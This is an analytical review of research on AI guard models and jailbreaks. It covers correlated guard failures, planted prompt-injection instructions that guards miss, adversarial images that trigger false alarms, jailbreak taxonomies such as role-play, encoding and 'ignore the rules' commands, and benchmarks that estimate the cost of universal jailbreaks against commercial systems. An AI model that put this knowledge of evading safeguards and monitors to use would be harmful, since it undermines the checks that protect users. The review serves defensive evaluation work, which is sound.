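*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measures how often three guards agreed about the same answers from models that consult documents, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66, and the two pairs that included Google's ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48. Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers on average and WildGuard 20%. Together with the kappa, these rates imply that both flagged about 12% of answers, WildGuard alone flagged about 8%, and Llama Guard alone about 2%. Adding a second guard could therefore change many decisions. But the agreement scores don't show which guard was right, so WildGuard's additional flags could be false alarms or harmful answers that Llama Guard missed.

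Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, counted shared misses directly, using 560 actions that a guard should stop an AI agent from taking. One of the five guards was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, were chat models instructed to judge each action.

| Pair | First guard misses | Second guard misses | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, observed |
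|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chat models | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one chat model | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers, meaning how many unrelated guards of the same average quality would let through as much as the pair does:

$$n = \frac{\ln p_{AB}}{\ln\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two miss rates and $p_{AB}$ is the rate at which both miss the same input. The two chat models in the table count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one chat model count as about 2.1. All six pairs of chat models had significantly correlated misses, including those that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model. A judge from a third vendor showed the same pattern.

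Some actions are harder for every judge to recognise as dangerous. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on the method, so it is unclear how much of it comes from a more specific flaw the models share. The rules also had an advantage, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after testing on another. On the third set, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, and their misses overlapped more with those of the chat models.

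Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for purpose-built guards from different makers. Guards trained on the same public examples might share more failures than Yang's chat models, while guards with different policies might share fewer. Changing vendors may not reduce shared failures much by itself. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested models on true and false statements and found, by one method, that two models agreed on a wrong verdict at a rate of 9.8% within model families and 8.9% across them. Another method gave 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

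### False alarms that stay with one guard

Guards can differ much more when an attacker targets one of them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms instead of missed harm. They subtly altered harmless pictures so that a guard would label them unsafe, which could lead a service to refuse legitimate requests. They made pictures to attack each of four image guards and tested them on all four. The pictures fooled the targeted guard 75.6 to 85.9% of the time and the others 0.7 to 3.7% of the time. Two of the guards, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, came from the same project, yet pictures made for one rarely fooled the other.

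Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different image encoders, which fits the earlier finding that pictures made to jailbreak one vision-language model rarely work on another. They didn't test the explanation by comparing guards with the same encoder. They also didn't try to make pictures that transfer, because they imagined an attacker who wants to disrupt a competitor's service without affecting the attacker's own. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary harmful pictures get past several guards.

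### Gaps in what guards cover

Guards can also fail together because their makers defined harm the same way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 to check the work of AI agents. The guard flagged 85% of violations in a purpose-made set of agent actions, but only 54% of 35 instructions that attackers might plant in an agent's emails or files. It wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless items in both tests, 9% and 10%, so a change in how readily it flags items doesn't explain the drop.

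Ray attributes this gap to Llama Guard's list of hazards, which describes harmful content. A planted instruction may only ask the agent to send an email or make a payment, which is harmful because the user never authorised it. Any guard with a similar list would probably have the same gap. However, Ray tested the instructions without the surrounding conversation, and some contained no sign of who had given them. A panel of judges from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with the correct labels. They may have shared a blind spot or lacked the information needed to answer correctly.

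Pham and colleagues found a similar gap in guards from two makers. On a test of agents' recorded actions, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 7.3, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 8.3 and 9.8. They then retrained the smaller Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, including prompts, conversations and records of agents' actions. Its score rose to 66.4, which suggests the main problem was the narrow range of formats in its earlier training.

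The guards didn't share every weakness. On one test of whether actions complied with a written policy, Llama Guard 3 scored 59.5 and the larger Qwen3Guard scored 8.0. On another, they scored 13.2 and 70.4, respectively. One shared weakness is therefore a poor basis for predicting others.

### Who produced the refusal?

Most tests of commercial products measure the whole system, so they don't show whether a guard or the main model stopped a request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. A guard that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the main model never answers, so every refusal has only one source. The guard's share is

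$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

They put WildGuard in front of two open vision-language models and tested 100 harmful prompts in each condition.

| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, with the harmful request in a picture | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
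| The original request, before encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A real guard could never see the original request behind an encoded one, because the attacker sends only the encoded version. Some evaluation software makes it easy to show the guard the original by mistake, since it doesn't distinguish what the attacker sent from the request behind it. A developer that tested its guard this way would greatly overstate the guard's value.

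Guards from two makers also missed all the same requests when Zhang and colleagues put the requests in pictures. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any pictures, harmful or harmless, because neither accepts images. A third guard, which does accept images, blocked 99 requests in both forms.

This makes comparisons of whole systems misleading. With one main model, the system with the image-capable guard refused 100 of the requests in pictures and a system with a text-only guard refused 91. The image-capable guard produced 99 of its system's refusals and the text-only guard produced none, but this difference barely shows in the totals. It is clear with Pixtral, a main model that answers many such requests. Attacks on Pixtral succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with the image-capable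 one.

Two products can have similar scores while relying on different safety layers, and a jailbreak that defeats both may exploit a different weakness in each. To learn whether a guard's failure transfers, a tester needs to record the guard's own decision on each prompt. These records don't show how much harm the guard prevents, because the main model might have refused the requests the guard blocked.

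### Using transfer to detect attacks

Defenders can also benefit when jailbreaks transfer. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, let a very small model answer each prompt before the large one sees it. In their main tests, the small model wrote 20 draft answers, which users never saw. Llama Guard 2 then checked each draft together with the prompt, and the system refused the request if the guard judged more than 15% of the drafts unsafe.

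This method reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with using the same guard on the prompt alone. Misses fell by 57% for machine-searched suffixes but only 7.7% for prompts in fluent language. Compared with a guard that waits for the large model's answer, the method reduced misses by 17.4% on average, but the results varied so widely that it must have done worse in some cases.

It detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Checking the prompt alone took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, and waiting for the large model's answer took up to 334 seconds with one model. All three methods handled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly. Those prompts were everyday writing and reasoning tasks, so the result doesn't show how the method would treat legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

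The method doesn't depend on transfer in the strict sense. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, dates from 2022 and has no refusal training, so it may produce harmful text in response to a plain harmful request as well as a jailbreak. The guard can use that text as a warning, but it doesn't show that the small and large models share a weakness. An attacker who knows the method could look for prompts that draw harmless drafts from the small model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the models divide up text differently.

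### When a second guard helps

Correlated misses reduce the benefit of a second guard without removing it. Yang found a median correlation of 0.43 for pairs of chat models when counting referrals to a human as misses. At that level, two guards that each miss 10% of harmful requests would both miss 4.9%, about half as many as one guard alone. Someone who assumed independent misses would expect 1%, an almost fivefold underestimate.

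A guard's accuracy on its own is a poor predictor of how much it adds to other guards. Yang added various guards to each possible group of three chat models and totalled the dangerous actions that only the added guard caught. The total was 22 for a fourth chat model and 86 for a rule-based guard. Adding rules for cloud services lowered the rule-based guard's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no more of the actions that the chat models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own but still caught nine that the chat models had missed.

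Unrelated errors aren't enough either. A guard that decides by tossing a coin has errors unrelated to any other guard's. Adding it would halve the misses but also block half of all legitimate requests. False alarms add up even with better guards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined seven safeguards, including one guard model, and found that the full system refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they expected from adding up the results for each safeguard.

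Most of those layers also added little protection. With one open model and one kind of attack, the guard alone reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. One other layer reduced it only to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. The guard's protection also depended on the attacker's method, since 19% of attacks of a second kind got past it.

Attackers can also search for inputs that defeat two guards at once. Ray let an attacker choose the best of 12 rewordings for each of 34 planted instructions that a judge had originally flagged. The miss rate rose by 45 percentage points for one judge and 64 for another. It still rose by 41 points when the system blocked anything that either judge flagged, so the second judge gave little extra protection. The sample is small and selected, but it shows why two guards that rarely miss the same ordinary test prompts may still fail together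 once someone attacks the combination.

A second vendor's guard is therefore most worth buying when it can check something the first cannot, such as pictures or the model's answers, or when it enforces a policy the first lacks. If both guards check the same text against similar rules, the second may still be worth buying, but the buyer should first test it on harmful requests the existing guard misses and count the additional harmless requests it blocks.

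## Attack taxonomies: do the same categories work on different systems?

A vendor can't test its filters against every jailbreak. If jailbreaks fell into a few categories that worked on many systems, the vendor could test some examples of each and would know which failures in other systems to worry about. The most direct test of this idea is the 2026 jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium. Role-play and structured formats had the highest average success across eight systems, but the published results don't show how many of the systems each category worked on.

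### How researchers made the categories

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large collections of attacks, made at Anthropic. The researchers paid 324 people to try to make language models behave badly and collected 38,961 attempts. Reviewers then tagged 1,000 conversations, giving each one up to two of 20 topics. The researchers also plotted all the conversations in two dimensions, using a model's internal representations to place similar ones close together, and labelled the clusters by hand.

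Both methods mostly grouped attacks by subject, such as hate speech or violence, rather than by how they worked. Reviewers often chose the tag "Other", and the collection lacked a kind of role-play attack that Anthropic's staff had already found to work. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, so the categories reflected what a fairly small group thought to try.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a search for attack tactics in ordinary users' chatbot conversations. The researchers read roughly 200 harmful prompts and named 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to identify these and new tactics in nearly 17,000 prompts, which produced 105,438 recorded uses. Software merged tactics with similar definitions, leaving 5,688 clusters.

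The total number of clusters depends on how similar two definitions had to be to be grouped together, so it isn't a count of the ways to jailbreak a model. The prompts came from two collections of conversations, which separately gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters. Only about 740 clusters therefore seem to appear in both. Either the two groups of users had very different habits, or the software often split one tactic into several. The average prompt also contained about six tactics, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a failure.

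MLCommons took a stricter approach in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), which sorts attacks by how they change a prompt. Its taxonomy, version 0.7, covers text attacks that fit in a single message and has four families.

| Family | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning, or adds machine-searched text |
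| Encoding abuse | Puts the request into an unusual encoding or a structured format |
| Overt carriers | Tells the model to ignore its rules, or gives it a role or template to follow |
| Composition and ordering | Surrounds the request with harmless material, or splits and rearranges it |

The families divide into eight categories and then into 17 mechanisms, or leaves. Each division uses a single criterion, and each leaf needs at least one real attack as an example. Each included prompt goes into one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism, so testers can calculate a success rate for each category without counting any prompt twice. However, the taxonomy excludes prompts with no dominant mechanism, which could omit many real jailbreaks if users typically combine six tactics at a time.

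### Attacks and hazards

The taxonomy covers only attacks. MLCommons has a separate list of hazards, such as privacy violations and violent crime, because an attacker can ask about either with the same role-play prompt or in several other ways.

Failing to separate the attack technique from the subject of the request can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a tester uses role-play only to request hate speech and encoding only to request help with weapons. If the role-play prompts succeed more often, the tester can't tell whether role-play is the better attack or the model is less protected against hate speech. Trying every attack on every hazard separates the two explanations and helps a developer decide what to fix. A model that fails under role-play whatever the subject probably needs safety training on role-play, while one that fails on privacy under every attack probably needs more training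 on privacy.

### Eight models and eleven attacks

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (October 2026) reported a test of this kind on eight open-weight models from seven developers: Google (two models), Alibaba, DeepSeek, Liquid AI, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They gave every model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, both in plain form and rewritten with jailbreak attacks. They implemented twelve attacks but excluded one from the analysis because of a problem with their automated judge.

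The judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much it would help someone carry out that behaviour. A 2 on either scale normally made the answer unsafe, so an answer could fail for endorsing a crime without giving any useful help.

The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Role-play and templates had the highest average rate, 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Rates for encoding, direct commands to ignore the rules and both categories of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%, slightly above the rate for plain requests.

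Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they make a request look legitimate or supply a format for the answer than when they only change the request's surface form. Angell and colleagues' study of 20 models found a similar contrast between personas and ciphers. Maple and colleagues add that some models may have been unable to read the encoded requests, which may also be one reason ciphers did poorly in Angell's study.

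### How many models did each category work on?

The three smallest models account for essentially all of the overall decline in safety under attack. They became about 21 percentage points less safe on average, compared with 7.57 points across all eight models, so the five larger models must have become very slightly safer on average.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues propose several explanations:

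- The models may have failed to understand or follow the rewritten requests.
- They may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused it, whatever it asked for.
- The judge may have missed harmful answers that were themselves disguised.

The choice of requests may also have contributed. The researchers had first tried about 12,000 plain requests on 12 systems and kept only those that drew unsafe answers from at least two. Because the plain versions of these requests were already known to work sometimes, the rewritten versions had more room to do worse.

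These differences make the category averages hard to interpret. Role-play's 35.7% could mean that all eight models failed about 36% of the time, or that the three small models failed 90% of the time and the other five about 3%. The average shows only that at least three models gave some unsafe answers, because if only two had, it could not exceed 25%.

MLCommons has not published a table of results by category and model, which would settle the question, because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. It plans to release these results in later versions. Cisco (2026), in a report on 15 models, recommends that developers publish success rates for each family of attack with every new model. That would let outsiders compare categories across vendors if the vendors used the same families and tests.

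Even if role-play worked only on the three small models, it would still have worked on models from three developers (Google, Alibaba and Liquid AI). That would be a useful warning to other makers of small models but little evidence about the large ones.

How the researchers prepared the attacks also affects the comparison. They chose the settings that worked best on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. A version of the Qwen model was also one of the eight under test, and one attack used it to write prompts, so its failure rate may be too high. However, the newer large models from Google and DeepSeek were among the three that became safer under attack, so sharing a developer with a model used to tune the attacks was evidently not enough to make them vulnerable overall.

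### Hazards look more alike under attack

The hazards differed much more in the plain test than under attack.

| Hazard | Plain request unsafe | Attacked request unsafe | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
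| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Across all 11 hazards, the rates ranged from 1.56% to 20.31% for plain requests and from 14.78% to 22.66% under attack. Maple and colleagues explain that models refuse the most serious requests when they recognise them, so an attack that disguises such requests has more refusals to overcome. A developer that tests only plain requests could conclude that its model is much safer on violent crime than on hate speech, when the difference under attack is only about five percentage points.

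The two sets of rates are still related, with a correlation of about 0.5 across the hazards. The exact order of the hazards is uncertain because the lowest rate for plain requests represents just 3 unsafe answers out of 192, and the requests weren't a random sample of each hazard. The averages also don't show whether every model was weak on the same hazards.

### The judge's error rate

The judge's reported accuracy doesn't fit these results. Maple and colleagues report that it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If $u$ is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge should flag this share of all answers:

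$$0.836\,u + 0.379\,(1-u)$$

The result is 37.9% if every answer is safe, and higher if any are unsafe. But the judge flagged only 18.65% of the answers to attacks, so the error rate can't apply to the benchmark's answers as a whole.

One possible explanation is that the paper defines the 37.9% figure incorrectly, although it twice defines it as the share of safe answers that the judge flagged. If the figure were instead the share of flagged answers that were safe, false alarms would make up about 7 of the 18.65 percentage points, which is possible.

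It seems more likely that the figure is right for the sample on which the researchers measured it but not for the benchmark. The sample had 859 answers from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems, which allow 1,800 combinations. The researchers don't explain how they chose among them. If the sample contained few outright refusals, it would have been unusually difficult to judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), for example, uses a labelled collection that deliberately leaves out explicit refusals to concentrate on ambiguous answers. Suppose a judge never flags a refusal but flags 37.9% of other safe answers. If 70% of safe answers are refusals, it will flag only 11.4% of safe answers overall.

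The results for violent crime support this explanation. The judge flagged only 3 of the 192 answers to plain requests, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2% of the safe ones. Its accuracy must depend heavily on the kind of answer.

Attacks change the kind of answer a model gives, so part of the rise from 11.08% to 18.65% could come from extra false alarms on stories and other unusual answers. Role-play might look more effective than it is for the same reason, while encoding might look less effective than it is if the judge misses encoded harmful answers. MLCommons (2026) warns that overall accuracy can hide a judge's blind spots and recommends measuring errors for each family of attack, but the benchmark gives only overall rates.

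Judges' error rates also vary by hazard. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's tests of commercial systems, the judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

Human labels are also imperfect. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers in the MLCommons sample and agreed well on which were unsafe, with a score of 0.88, but only one person labelled each of the rest. Ganguli and colleagues found much lower agreement on which attacks had succeeded, between 0.32 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More specific instructions may help. *GuidedBench*, which reviewed 37 jailbreak studies, reports that criteria written for each request reduced the variation between judges by at least 76%.

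### Do people agree on the categories?

Categories are of little use for comparing systems if two testers would classify the same attack differently. The best evidence on this comes from *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers. It sorted them into a taxonomy with 507 leaf categories and a simpler 24-cell grid that combines four attacker aims with six kinds of technique.

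Two people who classified the same 115 attacks chose the same cell 86.1% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement on the leaves was 0.70. When a second language model reclassified 200 attacks, it agreed with the first on the attacker's aim 94.5% of the time but on the full cell only 80.5% of the time. Most disagreements concerned the technique, which a mechanism-based taxonomy depends on. The test used attacks described in papers, and a tester who has only a prompt may find it harder to tell how the attack works.

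*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports much lower agreement, only 0.053 overall among six AI labellers, which is hardly better than chance. The labellers agreed more on narrow categories such as password cracking (at least 0.60) than on broad ones such as malware (0.37). Most of these categories are kinds of cyberattack, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreak categories.

### Do different taxonomies match?

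Researchers also disagree about what the categories should be. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 attacks mainly by how an attacker produces them, for example by hand or with feedback from a model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* sorts attacks by the training weakness they exploit. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) notes that its own classes do not match one-to-one with the three in another scheme.

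Two schemes can differ even when both are described as sorting attacks by mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) used seven families to label 1,364 conversations in which students attacked an Italian language model. These families group several techniques differently than the MLCommons families do.

| Technique | MLCommons family | Giarrusso and colleagues' family |
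|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Overt carriers | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
| Harmless-looking context | Composition and ordering | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
| Splitting up the request | Composition and ordering | Cognitive overload |
| Rewording | Perturbation | Encoding and obfuscation |
| Unusual encoding | Encoding abuse | Encoding and obfuscation |

Whether a failure recurs across models can depend on how attacks are categorized. If role-play works on one vendor's model and a harmless-looking context works on another's, both models have failed to the same family of attack under Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme, but to different families under the MLCommons scheme. Success rates under the two schemes wouldn't be comparable even if the families matched, because Giarrusso and colleagues let one conversation have several labels, while MLCommons allows only one.

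Inconsistent names cause further confusion. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for the search method behind the 2023 adversarial suffixes. Broad categories can also make unrelated failures look alike. In their own taxonomy, 60 of the lowest-level categories each held at least ten different techniques, including one with 126 attacks that use altered images.

Existing tests do little to connect the schemes. HarmBench, the public test set that Chang and colleagues drew on, covers at most four of the 24 cells in Iyer and colleagues' grid. Two leading tests for AI agents cover two other cells, so a result on HarmBench can't confirm a result on either agent test.

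### Does a label help predict failures?

A more demanding test is whether knowing a prompt's category helps predict its success on another system. The category has to improve on a simple alternative, which is to look at how often the same prompt works on other systems. One could predict the failure rate of system B on a prompt by adding three numbers:

$$\text{predicted rate} = d + s_B + c_{B,k}$$

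Here $d$ is the prompt's average success rate on other systems, $s_B$ is how much weaker B generally is than those systems, and $c_{B,k}$ is B's additional weakness against category $k$. Suppose a role-play prompt works 40% of the time on other systems and B is generally 10 points weaker. Without the category term, the predicted success rate on B is 50%. If B has failed on other role-play prompts 15 points more often than expected, the prediction rises to 65%. The category is informative if including it makes predictions more accurate on prompts the tester has not yet tried on B.

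A category can have a high average success rate and still fail this test. If role-play prompts work well on every system, $d$ already accounts for that. The label would still help with a new prompt whose $d$ is unknown, but it would not identify a weakness specific to B or shared by only some vendors.

None of these taxonomy studies reports such a test, and the earlier evidence is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' study, one technique nearly always worked on six models and hardly ever on four others, a difference that an average would hide. But Chang and colleagues found that the most effective template often changed when they merely repeated a model's pretraining, so a weakness measured in one version may not predict the next version's weaknesses.

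The test requires results for individual prompts on several systems, which few benchmarks publish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page has results for 2,001 items and ten test subjects, but they cover only five jailbreak methods. Five methods might be enough to compare a few broad categories, but not the 17 lowest-level categories of the MLCommons taxonomy.

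## Four commercial systems under one test: shared techniques, unequal results

The MLCommons benchmark covered open-weight models, which people can run without a vendor's outer filters. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four vendors' commercial systems in June and July 2026, with the filters in place. The systems from SpaceXAI and Google failed often, while those from Anthropic and OpenAI never failed badly enough to count. At least 116 attacks must have broken both SpaceXAI's and Google's systems, but that much overlap would be likely even if their failures were unrelated.

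### The same attacks for every system

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it, 17 change its form and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced tester choose another 500 without tailoring them to any particular model.

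The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they screened the combinations in three stages. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. They called a combination that passed all three stages a universal jailbreak for that system and domain.

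Without a jailbreak, the systems almost always refused. The researchers sent each plain request ten times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. Claude Fable 5 failed on none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on one each, and Grok 4.5 on 15. When asked whether the requests were harmful, the systems either said yes or blocked the question, except that Grok called one request harmless. Misjudging the underlying requests as harmless therefore doesn't explain the systems' failures under attack.

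| System | Vendor | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The expert's combinations succeeded 77% of the time on Grok, compared with 6.3% for random ones, and 46% of the time on Gemini, compared with 1.8%. They were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But the expert found no universal jailbreak for the other two systems or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

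The judge, another OpenAI model, probably undercounted failures. People checked 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of unsuccessful ones. All the successful jailbreaks in that sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini, so the judge's miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems is unknown. Still, a different test gave a similar order. In August, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

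### What a jailbreak costs

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They cover only the fees for using the models and apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

A simple average doesn't work for a system with no jailbreaks, because it would mean dividing by zero. The researchers therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations one at a time. This attacker tests each combination on 8 requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. The expected cost is

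$$\text{cost} = c \times (8 + 95s) \times \frac{N}{W} \times D$$

$c$ is the average price of a request, $s$ is the share of combinations that survive the first 8 requests, $N$ is the number of combinations in the experiment, and $W$ is how many of them should pass both tests. $D$ corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike. Suppose a request costs 10 cents, a tenth of combinations survive, 10 in 1,000 pass both tests, and none are duplicates. The attacker will average 17.5 requests per combination and try about 100 combinations, for a total of $175.

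When no combination passes, the researchers set $W$ to 3. The reason is that if 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random ones would all fail only about 5% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3 in 1,000. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 333 combinations on average, from which the researchers calculate a minimum cost of about $14,200.

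The $14,200 minimum may be too high for the attacker in the model, who screens combinations first. The researchers give the same figure for an attacker who skips screening and tests every combination on 103 requests. Screening cut the estimated cost for Grok and Gemini by 78 to 91%, depending on the domain. By the published formula, it should also cut the minimum, because the attacker would discard nearly every combination after 8 requests. If $14,200 is right without screening, the minimum with screening is about $1,100.

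The ranking of the systems would not change after that correction, since the same method gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the domains where they failed. But the headline gap of more than a hundredfold compares a simple average with a minimum from a different calculation. If neither attacker screens, the minimum for Claude and GPT is 15 to 20 times Grok's cost and 2 to 7 times Gemini's. The real gap could still be much larger, because nobody knows how far above that minimum the cost of a Claude or GPT jailbreak would be.

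The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $24 in cybersecurity, its cheapest domain. Cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed when measured by the more elaborate method. One possible reason is that many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks were near-duplicates.

### Did Grok and Gemini share failures?

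FAR.AI's most direct evidence on transfer comes from individual techniques. For each technique, the researchers compared the success rate of attack combinations that included it with the rate of those that didn't. If attacks succeed 12% of the time with a technique and 9% without it, the technique adds 3 percentage points. Some techniques raised success on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped on only one system or in only one domain. The researchers illustrate each pattern with three techniques, so the examples don't show which pattern is more common.

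Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. These counts total 616, which is 116 more than the number of combinations, so at least 116 must have broken both systems, though not necessarily in the same domain. The same combination can therefore work on two vendors' commercial products with their filters in place.

Whether the systems share particular weaknesses is harder to tell. If their failures were unrelated, about 178 combinations would have broken both:

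$$500 \times \frac{385}{500} \times \frac{231}{500} \approx 178$$

The true overlap could be from 116, well below what chance would produce, to 231, well above it. The overlap among the random combinations would be more informative because so few of them succeeded. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 were for Gemini, so chance would produce only about one that broke both. An overlap of ten would be strong evidence that the two systems' failures are related, although some combinations may be stronger than others against any target. FAR.AI has the results needed to count this overlap but did not report it.

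The study's rank correlation of 0.93 compares expert attacks with random ones across the two weaker systems, Grok and Gemini, in each of the five domains. It means that expert attacks did best where random attacks also did well. It doesn't measure transfer between systems, because it could be just as high if Grok and Gemini had been weak in opposite domains.

Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had a universal jailbreak, so their results can't show a pattern of shared failures. None of the 385 expert combinations that broke Grok was universal on either system, which shows that success on a weak system is a poor predictor of success on a strong one. Some of those combinations may still have worked on a few requests. A combination that succeeded on half the requests in a domain would worry a vendor but wouldn't count as universal.

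### A common strength in biology

Grok and Gemini seem to share a strength more clearly than they share a weakness. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either system, and expert-guided search found none for Grok 4.5. The vendors' filters may explain this. The table shows the estimated cost of a jailbreak and the share of plain requests that each vendor's service blocked before the model answered.

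| Domain | Cost, Grok 4.5 | Cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, Grok 4.5 | Blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked, Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | None found | None found | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
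| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four services blocked most plain requests. But outside filters can't fully explain how well a system resists jailbreaks. OpenAI's service blocked almost no plain chemical requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, so the model itself must have refused nearly all of them. Claude Fable 5 also had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, but its outside filters blocked every plain request. Grok blocked some chemical requests, more than Gemini did, yet was the easiest to break in that domain.

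The judge could also have made biology look safer than it was, since it missed a third of successful biological jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every combination, even one that worked on all 72 biological requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. The bar was still reachable, because the researchers found biological jailbreaks for Grok's previous version.

In the other four domains, the costs rise in nearly the same order for Grok and Gemini, with a rank correlation of 0.8. With only four domains, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in six. Using the cost estimates without screening also lowers the correlation to 0.2. The data therefore don't establish that the two vendors have similar weak spots outside biology.

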